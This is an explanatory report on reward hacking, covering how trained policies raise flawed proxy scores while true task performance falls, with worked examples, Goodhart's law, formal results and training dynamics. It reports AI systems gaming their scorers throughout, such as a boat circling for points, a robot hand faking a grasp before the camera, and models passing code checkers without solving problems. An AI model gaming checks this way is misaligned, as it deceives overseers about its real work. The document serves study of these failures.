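# How a trained policy raises a flawed proxy score while its real task performance falls

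## What a proxy is and what it means to exploit one

Reward hacking is a failure in which a trained AI system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The score is a proxy for a goal that the designers cannot write down exactly, or cannot practically measure on every attempt during training. Reward hacking is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning the material.

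Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, of which four hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The score is the number of cells that a cheap sensor does not detect as dirty, so a cell covered by a rug counts as clean. The designer wants dirt in the bin, so Osei also counted deliveries but kept that count out of the score.

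Osei wrote two sets of rules by hand and ran each for 40 steps on 20 random layouts. The rules that cover any dirt underfoot with a rug averaged 24.0 on the sensor, the maximum, and delivered no dirt to the bin. The rules that carry dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the four units. Judged by the sensor alone, the two sets are about equal, with the rug rules very slightly ahead.

The sensor count is the proxy reward here, and the number of deliveries is the true reward, which measures how well the behaviour meets the designers' goal. The proxy gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward, when both are on the same scale. The grid starts with 20 cells that read as clean, and the sensor count rises from there by 4.0 under the rug rules and by 3.9 under the honest ones. In units of dirt, the gap is 4.0 for hiding and 0.3 for honest cleaning. The 0.3 is dirt the robot was still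 holding when time ran out.

Osei then trained a small neural network on the sensor score, with small bonuses for moving towards dirt or, when carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 practice runs on one fixed layout, it reached a sensor score of 23 and made no deliveries. Covering dirt takes a single action, while delivering it requires walking to the bin, and the sensor count has already gone up at pickup.

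### Policies, scores and training

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output a system could choose. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) and so to every complete answer. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an update to the model's internal numbers makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In one common method for training reasoning models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer becomes more or less likely depending on whether it scored above or below the group's average. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that this procedure amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

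For language models, the score usually comes from a reward model or a checker. A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which one they prefer, and its prediction becomes the score. A checker, often called a verifier, is a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs submitted code against a set of tests. Some developers instead prompt a second language model to act as a judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these methods discard information. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer gives the same mark to a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reach the same answer.

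The base policy is the policy before it is optimised against the proxy. Developers often prepare it by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example outputs and needs no score. A score can also influence outputs without being used in training. In best-of-n, a system draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its base policy. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. For example, if a base policy has only two possible outputs, an honest one with probability 0.9 and an exploit with probability 0.1, and training brings both to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. For an unchanged policy it is 0. If the exploit had started at 0.01, the divergence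 would be about 1.61, because the measure grows more when a rarer output becomes common. KL divergence does not measure whether the new behaviour is good.

Best-of-n also changes the output probabilities. If the exploit outscores the honest output, best-of-16 on the first of those base policies returns the exploit whenever it appears in at least one of the 16 draws. This happens 81% of the time and gives a divergence of about 1.42. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a general upper bound on this divergence for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 draws.

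True reward is an idealisation that nobody can measure directly outside toy environments. Experimenters instead use a gold reward, the best measurement they can get, and withhold it from training. It might be a set of independently written tests or a review by experts. When the proxy and the gold measurement both only accept or reject outputs, the hack rate is the share of outputs that the proxy accepts and the gold measurement rejects.

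### Goodhart's law and the boat race

The general idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was discussing monetary targets and considered the line a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

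Goodhart's law concerns real correlations. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which in April predict the number of weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would still marry and have children. Similarly, a clean sensor reading in the cleaning world correlates with a clean floor as long as the robot only vacuums and delivers. But training on the reading favours any behaviour that produces a clean one, including hiding dirt under rugs.

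OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early and often repeated example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI trained an agent, the reinforcement learning term for a system that acts in an environment, to play the game. Human players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that points would track progress round the course. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

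One remedy OpenAI proposed was learning from human demonstrations, since nearly all human players try to finish the race. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that easily measured proxies often work well, and that designers use them because stating the goal exactly is often difficult or infeasible.

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases of this sort. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which did find a way to get the reward.

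### What can happen to the task while the proxy rises

A rising proxy reward says little about the task by itself. Performance may improve along with it, stay where it was, or get worse.

Training on a proxy usually improves performance on the real task, which is why people do it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on sums with several decimal numbers. They used a checker whose errors they controlled, so they always knew the true share of correct answers.

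| What the checker accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% |
| Correct answers only | 85.6% |
| Correct answers, and half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Correct answers, and any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Correct answers, and any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The run with the exact checker is an exact-reward control, an otherwise identical training run that uses the true or gold reward. The "Certainly" run would look like a success without this control, since the model more than tripled its share of correct answers. But the flaw left that share about 21 percentage points lower than in the control.

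Wahi describes a system that identifies defects and an automatic search to improve its prompts, the written instructions given to a model. An AI judge graded the system's explanations. One revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on a score built from three countable features of legal writing: citations, legal jargon and length. The score gave no credit for correct answers. During training, the average score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions kept out of training fell from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.072.

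The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The score rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the set-up capped responses at 256 tokens. The model was prompted to give its answer at the end, so responses that ran past the limit lost it. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Because the model's performance started at chance, the result is better evidence of missing answers than of lost legal skill.

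The damage looks more or less severe depending on the measure. Sahoo and Shenk also logged a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. This reward stayed near zero throughout, because a model that is right about half the time gains little by answering.

Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. The rest of this report focuses mainly on this stage, because training then makes a system worse at its job. A flawed proxy does not always lead to overoptimisation. For example, one that adds the same bonus to every output's score still ranks the outputs correctly, as Wahi notes, so selecting by that score does no systematic harm.

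### Random error, wrong goals and intent

A score can be wrong often without being exploitable. In the arithmetic experiment, the checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random left the model at 82.2%, close to the exact checker's 85.6%. Under that random checker, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0.5 on average, whatever its wording, so the model could raise its average score only by answering correctly more often. Under the "python" rule, however, a wrong answer containing the word earned the full 1, and the model began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output.

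Gupta and Joshi also distinguish errors that depend on some property of the response, which a policy can learn to trigger, from random errors, which it cannot. Random errors mostly slow learning, so a training run of fixed length may end with worse performance. When Egashira and colleagues trained a different model, OLMo3-7B, with a checker that rejected half of all correct answers at random, it finished at 80.0%, compared with 93.5% with the exact checker.

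Reward hacking also differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns the wrong goal even though its training reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general pattern as a policy competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations.

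The two failures differ in what happens to the reward. The boat's score was high while it circled in the lagoon, on the same course it trained on. The CoinRun agent's reward fell as soon as the coin moved, so anyone watching the reward would have noticed. The remedies also differ, because the boat needed a different score while the CoinRun reward needed no correction. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues blur this difference by listing goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can suffer from both, if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and it then generalises badly.

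A policy can exploit a proxy without knowing what the designers wanted or deciding to do something else, though words like "hacking" and "gaming" suggest both. Osei's network takes in the state of the grid, the robot's position and whether the robot is carrying dirt, none of which represents the designer's wishes. Best-of-n does not change the policy, yet in the two-output example, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 outputs raised the exploit's share from one output in ten to about four in five. Wahi argues more generally that optimisers can concentrate on a scorer's errors without any representation of them.

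Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking in large models as strategic because these models can reason about how others evaluate them. That ability may well help a model find exploits, but even behaviour that looks like deliberate deception can come from selection on a score. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to the evaluator as if it had taken hold, without grasping it.

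## When raising the proxy lowers the true reward

A proxy can score every output incorrectly and still do no harm in training. The harm depends on which outputs it scores too high and how good those outputs are.

### Errors that cost little

A constant offset in the proxy is harmless because it leaves the ranking intact, but random noise does cost something. Let the proxy reward of an output be X + Z, where X is its true reward and Z is an error. Assume that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the base policy's outputs, and that the error is independent of the true reward, so good and bad outputs are equally likely to get lucky. An output with a high proxy reward is then probably both better and luckier than average. If its proxy reward is d above average, its true reward is above average by an expected

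d × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. If the error's variance is nine times as large, only a tenth is.

For example, suppose X and Z both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Best-of-16 then returns outputs with an average proxy reward of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. Choosing by true reward would have given an average true reward of 1.77. With 1,000 draws, the average proxy reward is 4.58 and the average true reward is 2.29. True reward keeps rising with the number of draws, but only half as fast as the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth.

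The result changes if very large errors are common enough. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied keeping only outputs above a proxy-score cut-off and raising that cut-off without limit. If the error is independent of the true reward and its tail is light enough, expected true reward grows without limit, as long as true reward has no ceiling. But if the error has a heavy tail and the true reward a much lighter one, expected true reward returns to the base policy's average, because an extremely high score then almost always comes from a very large error, which carries no information about quality.

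El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the effect depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors produced only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When the errors followed a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal became negatively correlated among the measure's highest values.

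It is unclear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They took this as evidence that the errors are light-tailed too. Their favourable result also requires the errors to be independent of true reward, which they thought was probably not the case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the problem without assuming independence.

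If the proxy's error is independent of true reward, a better output is more likely to pass any cut-off on the proxy score, so selecting for high scores cannot push average true reward below the base policy's. The average can fall below that level only if the proxy overrates poor outputs more than good ones.

### An example with five outputs

Wahi constructed an example with only five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly. It has two alternative proxies.

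| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A ranks a, b and c correctly. Its serious errors are on d and e, which together make up only 4% of the base policy's outputs but get its highest scores. Someone who checked proxy A on a few dozen ordinary outputs would probably find it quite accurate.

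Best-of-n returns a given output if at least one draw produces it and no draw scores higher. The probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the base probability of scoring no higher than that output and G is the base probability of scoring lower. For output c under proxy A, F is 0.96 and G is 0.80. With eight draws, the probability of returning c is therefore 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or about 0.55. The same calculation for the other outputs gives these results:

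| Draws (n) | Share of c | Share of d | Share of e | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 28% | 7% | 1% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 27% | 58% | 15% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2% | 59% | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Up to eight draws, drawing more mostly replaces the worthless output a with something better. By then a has almost disappeared, and further draws increasingly replace c with d and e. At 100 draws, true reward is lower than with no selection. The proxy and its errors are the same in every row, so only the amount of selection determines whether true reward rises or falls.

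The same pattern also appears outside best-of-n. Wahi multiplied each output's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward, as a simple stand-in for training that can shift probability freely. As this weighting grew stronger, true reward peaked at about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting.

Proxy B looks better because it scores b, d and e exactly right and c almost right. Its one large error is on a, which is worthless but scores 0.90, just above c. Because a makes up half of the base policy's outputs, best-of-n often selects it even with few draws, so true reward falls from the start. With two draws, proxy reward rises from 0.75 to 0.85 while true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.18. With eight draws, true reward is about 0.003.

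Researchers often sort such failures into four mechanisms, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018 and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes in plain terms. In regressional Goodhart, which includes independent noise, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a range where the usual correlation no longer holds, as with outputs d and e. In causal Goodhart, intervening on the proxy breaks its link to the goal, as when restricting wedding ring sales fails to slow population growth. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy for its own ends.

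### When a proxy could rank policies wrongly

An imperfect proxy is safe if increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that for most sets of policies, no interesting proxy of this kind exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank at least two of the available policies in opposite orders. Formally, the pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two functions. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Ties do not count as disagreements, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is really better.

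Two kinds of reward pair are always unhackable. In the first, the rewards are equivalent, meaning they put all policies in the same order, as when the proxy is the true reward plus a constant. In the second, at least one reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A trivial reward cannot conflict with the other reward's ranking, but it is also useless for training. The theorem is that there are no other unhackable pairs if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, in which one of the two rewards must be constant, but this leaves out the equivalent pairs that the theorem allows.

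The theorem is this strict because policies can randomise. Take three outputs with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. The proxy ranks the outputs correctly. A policy that always gives the middle output has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.5. A second policy, which gives the best output 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time, averages 0.6 on both. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the second has the higher true reward. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy must also match the relative sizes of the differences in true reward between outputs.

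Restricting the set of policies can make a proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot can only clean a room or skip it, a proxy that counts just the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

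More generally, they show that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, and any true reward, there is at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. But the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the cleaning robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time earns 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward.

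Considering only policies that do well on the proxy does not avoid the problem either, because the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the best contains an open set. The same is true of the set of policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic.

The theorem establishes that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. The pair of rewards in the three-output example is hackable, yet best-of-n under the flawed proxy picks exactly the outputs that the true reward would pick, so true reward rises with every extra draw. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Many of the wrongly ranked policies may be elaborate behaviours with low proxy reward that training would never come across.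 They give the example of a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change.

### Why training can pass through a good policy

Predicting a decline therefore requires an account of the path training takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never randomise. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Expected reward therefore increases fastest in the same direction everywhere in the solid. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true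 reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

With three outputs and a single choice, the solid is a triangle. Let the outputs be these:

| Output | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junk answer | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer | 1 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 0.2 | 1 |

The base policy gives each output a probability of one third, which puts it in the middle of the triangle. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to take probability from the junk answer, giving one third of it to the good answer and two thirds to the exploit. True reward rises along this path from 0.40 to 0.56, because even the exploit is better than junk. The path reaches an edge of the triangle when the junk answer's probability hits zero, with the good answer at 44% and the exploit at 56%. After that, the proxy can rise only if probability moves from the good answer to the exploit. As it does, proxy reward climbs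 from 0.91 to 1 and true reward falls to 0.20.

The angle between the two rewards in this example is 60 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle is below 90 degrees and the path starts inside the solid, the true reward must rise at first. Each time the path reaches a new face, it turns to the steepest direction that the face allows, and following that direction may lower the true reward. A smaller angle makes such a drop less likely.

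One set of experiments tested how often raising the proxy lowers the true reward in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Each proxy blended the true reward with an unrelated reward, in varying proportions. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That share would presumably change with a different mix of proxies, so it is not an estimate for practical systems, but it shows that a decline is neither rare nor inevitable.

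The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Along a path of steepest ascent, each unit of distance brings less additional proxy reward than the one before. If the designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × slope of the proxy in its steepest direction.

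In the triangle, the steepest slope is about 0.75, so with θ at 60 degrees the threshold is about 0.65. The first leg of the path gains 0.75 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. The leg along the edge would gain only 0.14, so training stops at the turn, where true reward is highest.

The stopping rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but stopping early gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. This happened because the rule protects against every possible true reward within the angle θ, and most of those would have kept rising for longer. The rule also fails if the designer has underestimated θ, and calculating the exact path is infeasible in large environments.

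A small scoring error can cause a large loss when actions have lasting consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent with a terminal goal, worth a large reward M, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards it. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything close to M again. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives M/20 for being at the instrumental goal. The agent can stay there and collect M/20 at every step, which averages more than reaching the terminal goal and waiting. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore never reaches the terminal goal.

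### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do damage even when it correctly measures everything it covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a designer who values several attributes of the world but gives the system a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of these four, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure.

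Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses up the resource exactly. True reward is 16. As the system raises the two measured attributes together and lowers the other two, true reward rises until all four stand at 5, for a total of 20. Beyond that point, the omitted attributes lose more than the measured ones gain, so true reward falls. If the omitted attributes cannot fall below 0, the proxy reaches its maximum with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each, and true reward ends at 14.1, lower than at the start.

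Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why true reward rises and then falls using sensitivity, their term for the increase in true reward that an attribute brings per unit of the resource it uses. In the example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 1/2 and well-being only 1/14, so trading well-being for revenue raises true reward. The sensitivities are equal when both attributes reach 5, and trading more well-being for revenue after that lowers true reward.

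Their main theorem covers any fixed proxy that increases with each attribute it includes but omits at least one that matters. If the system pushes such a proxy to its limit, true reward eventually falls to or below any chosen level, provided two conditions hold. First, for every level of true reward, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set, which here means roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the content example, the floor of 0 limits the loss to about 2 units.

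The compactness condition holds, for example, if true reward and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute, every attribute's sensitivity declines towards zero as the attribute grows, and raising any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system optimises it completely. In the example, stopping at the right moment would have secured the 20. If the system could leave the omitted attributes as they are, a suitable proxy would produce only real gains, but this requires protecting attributes the designer may not have listed.

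### Four possible curves

In best-of-n, whether true reward rises or falls as n grows depends on how good the outputs are at each position in the proxy's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four curves, in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the rise followed by a fall "reward hacking", a narrower use of the term than usual, and the fall followed by a rise "reward grokking".

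Which curve appears depends on whether higher-ranked outputs are better on average across everything the base policy produces, and on the true reward of the outputs at the top of the ranking. The first factor matters at the beginning. Going from one draw to two changes expected true reward by exactly twice the covariance between true reward and an output's percentile in the proxy's ranking, so the first extra draw helps if the two are positively correlated. (Some researchers build a correlation of this kind into the definition of reward hacking.) With very many draws, only the top of the ranking matters, because nearly all returned outputs come from there.

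| Higher-ranked base outputs are, on average | Towards the very top of the ranking, true reward | As n grows, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Rises | Rises throughout |
| Better | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Worse | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Worse | Falls | Falls throughout |

In the five-output example, true reward rises and then falls under proxy A, and falls throughout under proxy B. Khalaf and colleagues instead base their condition for the start of the curve on whether true reward rises at the very bottom of the ranking. This does not work for a curve that starts from a single draw. Under proxy B, true reward rises from e at the bottom of the ranking through d and b to c, yet the first extra draw lowers the average true reward because half of all outputs are the worthless a at the top.

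True reward can fall and then rise as the number of draws increases if the proxy is wrong about most outputs but right about the best ones. Suppose outputs in the lower half of the proxy's ranking have a true reward of 0.5, those in the next 49% have 0, and those in the top 1% have 1. The average true reward falls from 0.26 with one draw to 0.06 with five, then climbs to 0.63 with 100, so an experimenter who stopped at five draws would conclude that the proxy was useless.

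The curve can turn at most once if true reward itself changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Otherwise it may turn more often, so Khalaf and colleagues are too general when they also state that it can turn at most once for any bounded true reward. For example, suppose the lowest 50% of the ranking are bad outputs worth 0, the next 40% are good outputs worth 1, the next 9% are bad and the top 1% are good. Expected true reward then rises from 0.41 with one draw to 0.63 with three, falls to 0.29 with 25 and is almost 1 with 1,000. A decline therefore does not prove that further selection will only lower true reward, but there is no reason to expect a recovery without evidence about the top of the ranking.

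Researchers most often discuss the curve in which true reward rises and then falls, and some have fitted formulas to it for learned reward models. The same pattern appears in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), where the accuracy of standard best-of-n on GSM8k, a set of school-level math word problems, rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

Khalaf and colleagues deliberately produced the curve using 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, true reward eventually declined. With about 50 draws, a softened version of best-of-n that sometimes returns a lower-scoring draw achieved about 10% more true reward than always taking the top one. Tuning the softened version, or finding the best number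 of draws for the ordinary one, required gold scores for a sample of responses, because the proxy reward keeps rising both before and after the true reward peaks.

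## How training moves a policy from the task to the exploit

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the policy that generates the next batch of outputs, so a small early advantage for an exploit can compound.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem, and a checker gives each program 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Seven are honest attempts that fail. The eighth passes by using an exploit, without solving the problem. The average score is 1/8, so the exploit is 7/8 above average and each honest attempt is 1/8 below. The update makes the exploit more likely and the honest attempts less likely. The exploit then appears more often in later batches, and training reinforces it again each time it passes. Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, its growing share leaves less probability for honest attempts, including ones that would have succeeded.

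The exploit's advantage depends on how well the honest attempts do. If six of the seven had passed, the average score would have been 7/8, and the exploit would have been only 1/8 above it, like every correct program. If all eight programs had been honest failures, they would all have scored 0, and the update would not have reinforced any of them.

### A model with two strategies

A simple model, invented for this report, illustrates how an exploit replaces honest attempts during training. A policy uses the exploit with probability p and attempts the task honestly with probability 1 − p. The exploit always passes the checker. An honest attempt passes with probability s, and only if it is correct. The average proxy reward is then p + (1 − p)s, and the true reward, task success, is (1 − p)s.

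Assume that training raises the exploit's share in proportion to that share and to the exploit's lead over the average reward. The lead is 1 − [p + (1 − p)s], which equals (1 − p)(1 − s). The rate of change of p is therefore

dp/dt = ηp(1 − p)(1 − s),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the updates. The exploit spreads slowly at first because the policy rarely produces it, then quickly, then slowly again once few honest attempts remain.

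If attempts at the real task succeed with probability s = 0.35, raising the probability p that the policy uses the exploit from 0.01 to 0.99 lifts the proxy score from 0.36 to 0.99 and cuts task success from 0.35 to under 0.01. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

A small increase in p raises the proxy score by (1 − s) times the increase and lowers task success by s times the increase. Task success therefore falls by s/(1 − s) for each unit of proxy score gained.

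| Honest pass rate (s) | Time for the exploit to go from 1% to 99%, in units of 1/η | Task success lost per unit of proxy gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 14.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.65 | 26.3 | 1.86 |
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 9.00 |

Training shifts a policy to the exploit faster on hard tasks, because the exploit outscores honest attempts by a wider margin. But the policy rarely succeeds at hard tasks through honest attempts, so it has little task success to lose. On easy tasks the shift is slower, but more task success is lost. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time (s = 0.90), the proxy score can rise by at most 10 percentage points while task success falls by up to 90, so the training score alone may not reveal the loss.

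### Where the first exploit comes from

In the model, an exploit with a share of zero stays at zero. A policy has to produce the exploit before training can reinforce it.

Prime Intellect's company blog post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes tests of how rare an exploit can be and still take over. The researchers asked a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for including a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. They trained the model separately for each word tested.

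| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Under the two-strategy equation, each halving of a small starting share should add about the same number of steps. From "forgotten" to "midnight", each halving added about three. At that pace "Tuesday" would have needed about 28 steps, but it took more than 100. One reason is chance, since only about one batch in five would contain "Tuesday" at the start if a batch holds 128 stories. The lowest percentages are also rough, because they represent only one, two and three stories in 640.

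The equation may overstate how fast rare outputs grow. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the corresponding equation for the common training method that compares each answer with the average of its group. This version replaces p(1 − p) with p²(1 − p)² divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The exploit still grows whenever it passes more often than honest work. But with s = 0.35 and the same η, an exploit at 1% grows about 48 times more slowly than in the two-strategy model, while one at 50% grows about half as fast. A rare exploit can therefore stay rare for a long time before it suddenly spreads.

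Drawing more answers per problem makes early discovery of an exploit more likely. An exploit with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each answer appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 answers and 6.2% of groups of 64. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems and recorded the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploited the checker. Larger groups could make the onset earlier. The hack rate before training did not determine the onset by itself. Some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach it, and repeated runs of the same set-up reached it at different times.

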